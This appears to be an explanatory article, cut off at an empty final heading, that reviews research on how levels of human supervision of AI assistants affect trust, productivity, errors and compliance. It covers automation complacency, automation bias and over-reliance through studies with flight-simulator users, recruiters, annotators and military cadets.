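# How the level of human supervision of AI assistants affects trust, productivity, errors and compliance

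## Levels of supervision and the four outcomes

AI assistants are programs that draft text, give advice or carry out tasks on a person's behalf. The level of supervision is how much of an assistant's work a person checks and at what point. Some people read everything before it takes effect, some look over the finished result, and some check nothing. The level of supervision can affect the user's trust in the assistant, the amount of work done, the errors that remain in it and compliance with laws and policies. A change that improves one of these outcomes may worsen another. For example, checking every action takes time, and a person with hundreds of actions to check may stop reading them closely.

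### One task at nine levels

One example is a clerk who answers refund requests at an online shop. The shop gives a full refund within 30 days of delivery and store credit after that, and a manager must sign any refund above $200. An AI assistant can read the customer's message, look up the order, work out the refund, draft the reply, send it and trigger the payment. The shop could divide this work between the clerk and the assistant in at least nine ways.

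| Level of supervision | What happens to the refund requests | When the clerk can catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The person works alone | The clerk reads each request, decides and writes the email | While doing the work |
| The AI advises | The assistant suggests a decision; the clerk decides and writes the email | Before deciding |
| The person approves each action | The assistant prepares email and payment; neither goes out until the clerk approves | Before each email |
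| The person approves the plan | The assistant proposes how to handle the morning's 80 requests; the clerk corrects the plan, and the assistant carries it out | Before the work starts |
| The person watches and can interrupt | The assistant sends one email after another while the clerk follows on a screen with a stop button | During the work, if the clerk is quick enough |
| The person reviews finished work | The clerk reads all 80 emails at the end of the day and repairs the bad ones | After the customer has the email |
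| The person checks a sample | The clerk reads ten of the 80 | Afterwards, and only in those ten |
| An automated check refers some cases | The assistant settles the requests it is confident about and sends the rest to the clerk | Before the email, in the referred cases only |
| Nobody checks | The assistant handles everything | When a customer complains |

These levels can't be strictly ranked, because how much of the work a person checks can vary independently of when they check it. A clerk who reads all 80 finished emails spends more time on supervision than one who approves a plan, but the clerk who approves the plan can stop a bad policy before it reaches any customer. Approving the plan does not protect against the assistant later misreading the delivery date in a single request. Under selective automation, where the assistant refers only selected cases to the clerk, the clerk never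 sees the requests on which the assistant is confident but wrong. A shop can also combine levels, for example by approving large refunds one by one and checking only a sample of small ones.

The idea of a scale comes from engineering research on remotely controlled machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten levels of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) then divided a system's work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In this model, each function has its own range from fully manual to fully automatic. The refund assistant could therefore look up orders without supervision but still need a person to click before it sends anything.

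*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels for AI agents, which are assistants that take actions themselves, by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Governance work has adopted this scheme, including the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which calls for stricter controls as autonomy rises. The five roles only partly match the levels in the table. An approver approves actions only in specified risky situations, which is close to the referral of selected cases, while an agent that needs permission for every step belongs at the operator level. None of the five roles is specific to reviewing finished work or checking a sample.

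Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of. In their example, the model, the tools, the computer and the user's request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI) stay the same, and only the user's role changes. At the collaborator level, the user edits the agent's plan directly and can take over the work at any time. At the consultant level, the user can only comment and ask for changes, and the agent rewrites the plan. A very capable agent can therefore work under close supervision, and a less capable one can run unattended on a simple task.

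### The four outcomes and their measures

**Trust** is a person's stated belief that the assistant will do the job well. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, for example, participants rated 12 statements such as "The system is reliable" on a seven-point scale. That questionnaire is among the most popular in the field, but *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reports that it is less sensitive than some alternatives and leans towards positive answers. The paper also found that researchers wrote their own questions more often than they used any established measure. Trust scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

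A shop should want calibrated trust, which matches how accurate the assistant is on each kind of case, so a high trust score is not always a good result. If the assistant handles ordinary returns correctly but gets claims about damaged goods wrong, a clerk with calibrated trust would accept its handling of the returns quickly and check the claims carefully.

**Productivity** here means throughput, the work completed per hour of human time, including time spent on checking and repair. Suppose the assistant drafts 100 emails in a few minutes, and the clerk spends two hours checking them and half an hour repairing the bad ones. Throughput is then 40 emails per hour. Counting only the assistant's drafting time would give a much higher figure, but it would be a poor measure of the shop's costs.

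**Errors** need two measures. The detection rate is the share of the assistant's errors that the supervisor catches, and escaped errors are those that remain in the work after supervision. If ten of 100 drafts are wrong and the clerk catches seven, the detection rate is 70% and three errors escape. If a better assistant makes only two errors and the clerk misses both, fewer errors escape even though the detection rate is zero. Studies that report only the quality of the final work don't show whether few errors escaped because the supervisor caught most of them or because the assistant made few.

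**Compliance** means following a law, policy or instruction. The usual measure is the share of audited cases that follow the rule. Compliance overlaps with the absence of errors, but a correct $250 refund can still break the shop's policy if no manager signed it, and a misspelled name is an error that breaks no rule. Some rules concern the supervision itself. If a policy requires a clerk to read each email before it goes out, a clerk who approves unread emails violates it even if every email is correct.

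### Reliance, and the other meaning of "compliance"

Reliance is how a person acts on the assistant's output, by accepting, editing, checking or rejecting it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their output, proposes measuring trust and reliance separately, using questionnaires for trust, which is an attitude, and observed behaviour for reliance.

Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but not always. A clerk with 300 requests in the queue may approve drafts without trusting them, and Kohn and colleagues give high workload as one reason why behaviour is a poor guide to trust. People also rely more on themselves when they think more is at stake. A self-confident clerk may think well of the assistant and still write the emails personally, believing they will be better.

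The evidence on how far stated trust and behaviour diverge is mixed. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites work that found a strong relationship between them, alongside several studies that found large gaps. In a recent example from education, the students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) considered teaching assistants and instructors more credible than AI, yet relied more on the AI, partly because of social barriers to asking a person. That result comes from interviews and think-aloud sessions, so it is better evidence of why trust and reliance can diverge than of how often they do. For the refund clerk, a rising approval rate does not demonstrate rising trust, so a study needs to measure both.

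The word "compliance" can also cause confusion, because in research on alarms and warning systems it often means following the machine's advice. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance from reliance as two responses to a warning system. In later work, compliance means acting when the system gives an alarm, and reliance means taking no action when it gives no alarm. In the X-ray study, compliance was the share of the aid's "target present" signals that participants confirmed, and reliance was the share of its "target absent" signals that they accepted. By that definition, a clerk who follows the assistant's advice to pay $250 without a signature has "complied" while breaking the shop's policy. Here, compliance always means following rules, and following the assistant's advice counts as reliance.

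### How supervisors go wrong

Over-reliance means accepting the assistant's output when it is wrong. For example, the assistant offers $90 for a jacket that cost $60, and the clerk approves. Under-reliance means rejecting or discounting the output when it is right, as when the clerk distrusts a correct calculation, redoes it by hand and gets it wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that over-reliance is a behaviour, usually unintended, and that skilled professionals can over-rely too. One of its examples is a court brief in which lawyers cited six cases that a language model had invented.

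Experiments often measure both failures by asking people for an answer before and after they see the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the four outcomes this produces. When the person starts out right and the advice is wrong, keeping the answer is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. When the person starts out wrong and the advice is right, switching is correct reliance on the AI and keeping the answer is under-reliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help (under-reliance), and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right (over-reliance). Over-reliance rose above 10% when several AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

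Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and found that researchers have not agreed on common measures. Twenty of the studies took people through the decision in several steps. This makes reliance easier to measure, but it doesn't match how the refund clerk works. Someone who approves drafts sees the assistant's answer first and may never form an independent one, so there is no earlier judgment to compare with the final decision. Researchers then have to know which drafts were wrong and count how many of those the supervisor approved.

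Automation complacency and automation bias describe how over-reliance comes about. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, usually after it has worked well. For example, after three weeks of good drafts, the clerk starts approving them after reading only the subject line. Automation bias is using the system's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. The clerk reads the draft carefully but doesn't open the courier's record before accepting the draft's statement that the parcel arrived late. The boundary between the two is not sharp. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) notes that researchers had typically studied them separately, and explains both in terms of attention, with complacency arising when other tasks compete for it.

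The resulting mistakes take two forms. In an omission error, a person misses a problem that the system did not flag. For example, the customer has already received a refund for this order, the assistant gives no warning, and the clerk does not notice. In a commission error, a person acts on the system's wrong advice, as with the $90 for the jacket. Approval fatigue means that a person checks requests less carefully as they answer one after another, as when the clerk reads the first 20 emails in full and skims the last 20.

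### The kinds of study

Researchers can compare levels of supervision with **separate groups** by assigning each participant to one level, preferably at random. For example, half the clerks approve each email, the other half review finished emails, and the researchers compare the averages. Because each clerk works at only one level, their behaviour there can't affect how they behave at another. But clerks differ in skill, so the study needs many of them to average out those differences.

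The alternative is to study **the same people under several conditions**. For example, each clerk might approve emails on Monday and review finished ones on Tuesday. The study then needs fewer clerks, because each is compared with themselves. But the order of the conditions can affect the results, since a clerk who saw the assistant make a serious mistake on Monday may be warier on Tuesday. Researchers usually address this by varying the order of the supervision levels from person to person.

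A study with **two factors crossed** varies two factors and tests every combination of them. For example, it might compare approving each email with reviewing emails later, under both a light and a heavy workload. This design can reveal an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the other. Separate studies of supervision and workload would not show that approving each email, for instance, might catch more errors than later review when the workload is light but no more when it is heavy.

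**Planted errors** are known mistakes that experimenters put into the assistant's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. For example, experimenters might change the amount in eight of 100 refund drafts and count how many the clerk corrects. Without planted errors, researchers may not know how many errors there were to find, and a good assistant may make too few for a useful count. However, participants who suspect a test may read more carefully than they would at work, and an invented mistake may be easier or harder to spot than the assistant's own.

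In a **randomised field trial**, the shop randomly assigns real clerks or requests to different levels of supervision and follows the results in ordinary operation. The workloads and consequences are genuine, but the researchers lose some control. The right answer to a disputed claim may be unclear, and an employer will hesitate to plant errors that could reach customers.

In a **comparison of usage records**, researchers compare the logs of clerks who approve each email with those of clerks who let the assistant send freely. The samples can be very large and the behaviour is real, but the clerks chose their own level of supervision rather than being assigned one. Those who let the assistant send freely may be more experienced or handle simpler requests, and either could explain a difference that looks like an effect of supervision.

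Many studies of AI at work compare people who have an assistant with people who do not. Even a well-run trial of this kind does not by itself compare levels of supervision. Suppose clerks working alone get six refunds in 100 wrong, and clerks who approve an assistant's drafts get four wrong. If the assistant would have got 15 wrong without any check, the clerks caught most of its errors. If it would have got two wrong, the clerks added errors by overruling good drafts. The trial's result is the same in both cases, and it does not show how sampling or later review would have performed.

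*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) observed that research had traditionally assigned a task either to the human or to the machine. It instead compared intermediate levels of automation in a simulated control task. An equivalent study in the shop would give at least two groups of clerks the same assistant and the same kinds of request, and vary only what each group checks and when.

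## Flight-simulator experiments on complacency

Aviation psychologists measured how well people supervise automated systems decades before AI assistants existed. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes supervisors miss failures. In two experiments, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch.

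The researchers varied the routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some participants, reliability stayed constant at either a low or a high level, while for others it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with the variable one. The researchers concluded that constant reliability had made participants complacent.

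When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied, so the failures were visible enough to anyone who was looking. Every participant had the same duty to supervise, but how well they did it depended on their other tasks and on how predictable the routine had become. A refund clerk who watches outgoing emails while answering the phone is in much the same position as the participants with three tasks.

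Every participant in these experiments had the automated routine, so the results can't show whether people would have caught more malfunctions without automation.

### The same events with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, made that comparison. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a waypoint on the map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right.

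Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 of them (3%). Participants with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Skitka's discussion gives their accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but the reported mean works out to 59%.

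Even so, the group with the aid did better overall. The table breaks down the average number of correct responses. The middle two rows are calculated from the error counts and the totals.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
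| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Users of the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than the group without it on events where the aid was right, and about six fewer where it was wrong or silent. At these rates, the aid would stop being worthwhile once it failed on roughly one event in five, assuming all events matter equally. If the events it failed to announce were engine fires and the others were routine radio calls, the group without the aid would have been safer despite its lower score.

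The table also shows that the supervisors added little. The aid was right on 88 events, and the people supervising it responded correctly to 88.7. They corrected between five and six of the aid's 12 failures, but failed to respond correctly to about five events that it had got right.

Participants' errors were more closely related to how they saw their own role than to excessive trust in the aid. On average, they underestimated the aid, thinking that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Participants who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). These correlations come from about 40 students who answered the questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining their own mistakes.

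### Adding a second person

Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, found that two-person crews did no better than people working alone at avoiding omission or commission errors. They compared 48 individuals with 48 crews on the same simulation, in which the aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Individuals and crews together averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each.

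The second person, the co-pilot, shared responsibility for monitoring but also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilot could press the buttons. The experiment shows that a busy colleague is a poor safeguard, and this arrangement is realistic for many offices. It does not show whether someone who judged each event independently, without seeing the aid's instruction, would have caught more.

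The same experiment tested three kinds of training. One group was told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and another that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how people come to make them. This third group averaged 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 for those told that they could verify and 3.31 for those told that they must. Displaying the word "Verify" next to every instruction made no difference.

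Skitka and colleagues found no effect of the training on omission errors. One likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives people a cue to check the gauges. When the aid misses something, they get no cue, so they have to watch the gauges all the time to catch it.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

Long before these experiments, Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that people can't watch in that way for long. The paper concerns industrial plants and aircraft, where automation leaves the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Citing vigilance research from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

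Designers automate a decision because the computer makes it better or faster than a person, then ask a person to check that the decision is correct. When the computer weighs more factors than the operator can follow in real time, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". The argument applies more to work that nobody could check without redoing most of it than to a refund, which a clerk can recalculate in a minute.

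Taking over from an automated system is difficult because manual skills fade without use (a question that also arises for doctors who rely on AI) and operators need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive at the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring lacks that feel when the system fails, and the situation is then unusual and requires more skill than average. The systems that fail least often may therefore need the most investment in operator training.

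Checking can also cancel out the benefit of automation. Bainbridge described a study in which operators performed worse with computer help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, as planted errors would, because operators would then stop trusting it.

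Much of this was reasoning from experience in control rooms, but Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the takeover problem directly in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision, and then made the program fail. They also measured situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on and what is likely to happen next. People with low awareness took longer to decide after the failure. The more control people had kept while the program was working, the less awareness they lost.

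The researchers thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People have to combine the relevant facts to work out a route, but not to accept one they are given. If this explanation is right, telling people to pay more attention will only partly help, since they can look at all the information and still not put it together.

### What changes as automation increases

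Endsley and Kiris suggested that an intermediate level of automation might be best, because it keeps people involved while still helping them. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) examined this idea in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given function or took over later functions, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

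Many of the original papers did not report effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations. A correlation of +1 means the outcome always rose as automation increased, and −1 means it always fell.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
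| Performance after it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people report it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse performance after a breakdown. The result for workload fell just short of statistical significance, and the result for awareness barely reached it. Individual experiments also disagreed. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, for example, people reported a higher workload (+0.80) but had better awareness (+0.60) as automation increased.

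The meta-analysis found no middle level at which people gain the benefits without any of the drawbacks. The trade-off seemed to become steeper where a system goes from presenting and analysing information to choosing the action. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

For the refund clerk, the boundary is between an assistant that displays the purchase price and delivery date and one that proposes a $90 refund. A clerk who is shown the price and date still has to apply the 30-day rule, and so has to take in the date, while a clerk who is shown a proposed refund can approve it without thinking about the date. The researchers base their explanation on a finding from memory research that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they are given. By this reasoning, approving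 each action involves a person less than it sounds, because the assistant has already made the choice.

The figure of −0.90 is the strongest in the meta-analysis but has the least evidence behind it, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The ranking method also measures how consistently an outcome moved in one direction, not by how much, so a correlation of −0.34 cannot be converted into a number of extra errors.

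In the breakdown measure, the automation stopped completely and people had to resume the task by hand. An AI assistant more often fails by producing a plausible wrong answer, so the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong. Skitka's events are closer to this kind of failure.

Most of the 18 experiments used students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should study them directly and base design principles on what they find. The meta-analysis can't settle this question because only three of its experiments used experts in realistic simulations. Those three showed no clear difference from the rest, but three experiments are too few to rule out a difference.

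### Is it rational to check less?

If a system is nearly always right, checking it less may be sensible. Suppose a refund assistant gets one draft in 100 wrong, a wrong draft costs the shop $50, and a careful check catches 80% of mistakes. Each check then saves an average of 40 cents. If a check takes a minute of a clerk's time at $30 an hour, it costs 50 cents, so the shop loses money by checking. If the assistant gets five drafts in 100 wrong, the same check saves an average of $2, well above its cost.

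On this view, a missed failure does not prove complacency, because someone who divides attention perfectly among three tasks will still miss a fault that appears while they are looking elsewhere. Calling a miss complacency requires a standard for how much checking the system's failures warrant, which a low detection rate alone doesn't provide.

By contrast, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives attention the central role. It concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome it, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's results fit the last claim only if "prevent" means "eliminate", because training reduced the bias but the best-trained group still followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions. Complacency among experts is also compatible with the rational account, since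 practice might teach people that frequent checking isn't worth the effort.

The 1993 experiments offer some evidence against a purely rational explanation. A person acting rationally should watch an unreliable routine more closely than a reliable one. But the researchers reported a difference between constant and changing reliability, and their constant condition included routines of low reliability. Checking more often could still be rational when reliability changes, because what a person learned ten minutes ago may no longer hold.

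Skitka's data are harder to explain as an efficient division of attention. If people with the aid had looked at the gauges less in order to concentrate on the joystick task, they should have done better at it. The experiment found no significant difference between the groups on that task, and participants with the aid reported putting in just as much effort. They also overestimated how often the aid was wrong, which should have made them check more. But the participants were students working for course credit, and nobody can calculate how much checking would have been best without knowing how serious each kind of mistake was meant to be.

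To separate the two explanations, researchers need to record what people look at as well as what they decide. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, which is following a system without consulting readily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, which is following it despite being aware of that evidence. Saving time could justify the weak form but not the strong form, in which the person has already spent the time looking. Skitka's experiment recorded only button presses, so a participant who never glanced at the gauge and one who saw it and still obeyed the aid received the same score.

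The distinction also affects which remedies work. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because people make errors with computer support for several reasons, and the usual responses, training and new procedures, do not address all of them. If clerks skip checks because checking isn't worth the effort, the shop could make it easier, such as by showing the delivery date beside the draft. That would do little for a clerk who sees the date and still defers to the assistant.

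*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies and notes that research on automation bias in modern AI-driven work remains limited. In driving, researchers can measure supervision directly by recording how often drivers look away from the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found a marked increase in these glances when the car was partly driving itself, but that the pattern was not consistent. For a clerk approving refunds, the equivalent measure would be how often they open the order record before clicking "approve". An experiment could compare this across assistants with different known error rates, with a set cost for each mistake.

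## Recruiters and annotators who check AI advice

Skitka's students had little reason to care whether they missed a gauge reading. Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether professionals also check less when an AI is more accurate. Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through a freelancing platform at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter read 44 applications for a software job and decided which applicants to call for an interview.

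The recruiters had to judge only mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that includes each person's maths score, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters clicked buttons to open the parts of a CV, so Dell'Acqua could record how much they looked at and how long they took.

Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AIs. The "Good AI" was the best algorithm that software engineers had produced in an earlier experiment, and its recommendations were right about 85% of the time. The "Bad AI" combined two middling algorithms from the same experiment and was right about 75% of the time. The "Perfect" AI was always right. The instructions stated how accurate each recruiter's AI was. Recruiters judged four applications alone, then eight under their assigned condition, with feedback after each decision.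 The results come from the last 32 applications, on which recruiters got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Recommendations followed | Seconds per CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | – | 20.2 |
| Bad | about 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30.2 |
| Good | about 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 18.8 |

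The accuracy and time figures for recruiters with an AI add the estimated effect of that AI to the average for recruiters without one.

The better AI did draw less effort than the worse one. But recruiters with the Good AI took about as long as those with no AI at all, so the difference arose because the Bad AI slowed people down. The extra ten seconds did not go into opening more of the CV, since all four groups made about eight clicks per applicant. (Fact-checkers in a later experiment put in less effort when the AI was confident.)

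The paper's headline finding is that recruiters with the Good AI were less accurate than those with the Bad AI. For interview decisions, the gap is one percentage point, with a p-value of 0.52, so chance could easily explain it. Dell'Acqua also combined each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence into a ten-point score, on which the Bad AI group led by about 0.2 points, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the control variables. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking" and leaves out these p-values. Even if the one-point gap is real, the Bad AI group spent about 19 more minutes on every 100 CVs to get one more decision right.

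In Dell'Acqua's theory, a recruiter can spend effort C to learn for certain whether an applicant is good, or save the effort and follow the AI. The recruiter checks only when the AI's chance of error exceeds C. A more precise AI leaves fewer such cases, so the recruiter checks less and misses any errors in the unchecked cases. Decisions are therefore perfect when the AI is useless, because the recruiter checks everything, and when it is flawless, but worse in between.

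The model's weak point is its assumption that effort always produces the right answer. Dell'Acqua calls this a simplification and expects the same tension in a model where effort only improves accuracy. But recruiters working alone were right 72% of the time, so if they put more effort into second-guessing an AI that is right 85% of the time, the result can easily get worse.

### Would the AI have done better alone?

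Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, pointed out that recruiters would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted everything the Good AI recommended, compared with about 74% when they used their judgment. Collins concluded that firms should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

On accuracy, the figures support Collins. Recruiters with the Good AI followed 74 of every 100 recommendations. Their score implies that they overruled about 18 of the AI's 85 right recommendations and only about eight of its 15 wrong ones. They let about half of the AI's errors through, as the phrase "asleep at the wheel" suggests, but they made more mistakes by rejecting good advice. When a person reviews yes-or-no recommendations, supervision improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrulings are right, and fewer than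 a third of these were.

By the same arithmetic, recruiters would have accepted only about one of the Bad AI's 25 wrong recommendations while rejecting 23 of its 75 right ones. People who scored 72% alone are unlikely to have spotted errors that well, so some of the rounded figures must be slightly off, and the split for the Good AI is only a rough guide. The overall comparison doesn't depend on that split. Recruiters barely improved on the Bad AI's accuracy and fell about ten points short of the Good AI's.

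Under-reliance was clearest with the Perfect AI. Recruiters overruled about 15% of its recommendations, even though they were told in the instructions that these were right in more than 99% of cases. It raised accuracy by about 17 points among less experienced recruiters, but by only 11 among more experienced ones, who were more willing to trust their own judgment.

Collins's remedy requires the firm to know that the AI is right 85% of the time on the firm's own applicants, so someone has to check a sample. The accuracy score also gives equal weight to a missed good applicant and a wasted interview, though few employers would consider them equally bad. Nobody in the OECD data had tailored a CV to beat an algorithm, but Dell'Acqua gives such tailoring as one reason firms keep people in the process. Recruiters who could recognise such CVs might overrule the AI correctly more often.

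Collins also doubts that the difference between the Good and Bad AI groups would replicate. The instructions described the Good AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the Bad AI as performing "well" with "some mistakes", so the groups saw different wording as well as different accuracy figures. Practice can't have added much to the difference, because eight applications would contain about one error from the Good AI and two from the Bad AI. Collins is more optimistic that the difference in time would replicate, and the evidence for it is much stronger.

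### When correcting an error takes work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a much larger experiment as evidence that people correct an AI less often when correcting it takes extra effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in them. Each worker marked each suggested figure in ten tables as correct or incorrect.

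The experiment crossed three factors. Half the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the other half only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half the workers could also earn a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the top 10% for accuracy. The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong.

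Workers who had to enter the right figure when they rejected an AI suggestion were more reluctant to disagree with the AI, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but did not differ after the researchers controlled for workers' characteristics. An employer that requires staff to write a replacement for every AI draft they reject should expect more bad drafts to go out, but fewer unnecessary rewrites.

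Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors. Among the roughly 1,230 workers who had answered questions about AI a week earlier, those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers did not assign these attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. Their advantage also depended on how often the AI was wrong. Four of the seven suggestions contained errors, which favoured suspicious workers. If only one in 20 had been wrong, needless rejections would have affected overall accuracy far more, and the sceptics might have been less accurate than the others.

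Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no difference to what workers did next. This doesn't necessarily contradict the flight-simulator results, because complacency took about 20 minutes to appear there and three tables may be too few to produce it.

Workers missed some errors because they didn't know enough to recognise them. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Closer attention would catch few more of these errors unless the workers also learned the rules.

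### Experts and people with nothing at stake

Both the students and the online workers were doing tasks that meant little to them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examined whether this explains why studies disagree about automation bias. Nine of the studies it collected found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers (people paid to do small online jobs) on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker evidence of the bias, and the four that found none also tested experts on familiar work.

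These few studies can't separate the effect of having a stake in the result from the effect of knowing the subject. Many of the studies that found the bias also involved predicting the future, which is harder than judging a case in front of you. Still, a recent experiment with pathologists fits the pattern. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that automation bias "in its purest form" occurred about 7% of the time, and that time pressure did not make it more frequent. Expertise does not fully protect people, since wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists too.

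*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

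When the AI's advice was wrong in the easier trials, cadets switched to it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and background in AI. Yet the cadets scored slightly higher on trust in AI, at 0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed that they were less likely to follow wrong advice. The cadets also changed their answers more often when their adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was described as still undergoing testing (4.6%). The public switched at almost the same rate in both conditions.

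Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education in AI may explain the difference, but people were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the two groups differed in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets also answered 77% of the practice questions correctly, against 52% for the public, and guessing would give 50%. People who do little better than guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice questions measure skill only roughly.

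The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice at similar rates, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures probably exaggerate under-reliance, because they appear to count people who kept a first answer that was already right as having rejected the advice. The percentages are based on 516 and 1,592 trials, which is roughly the number of all the easier trials with AI advice.

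### Ways to make people check more

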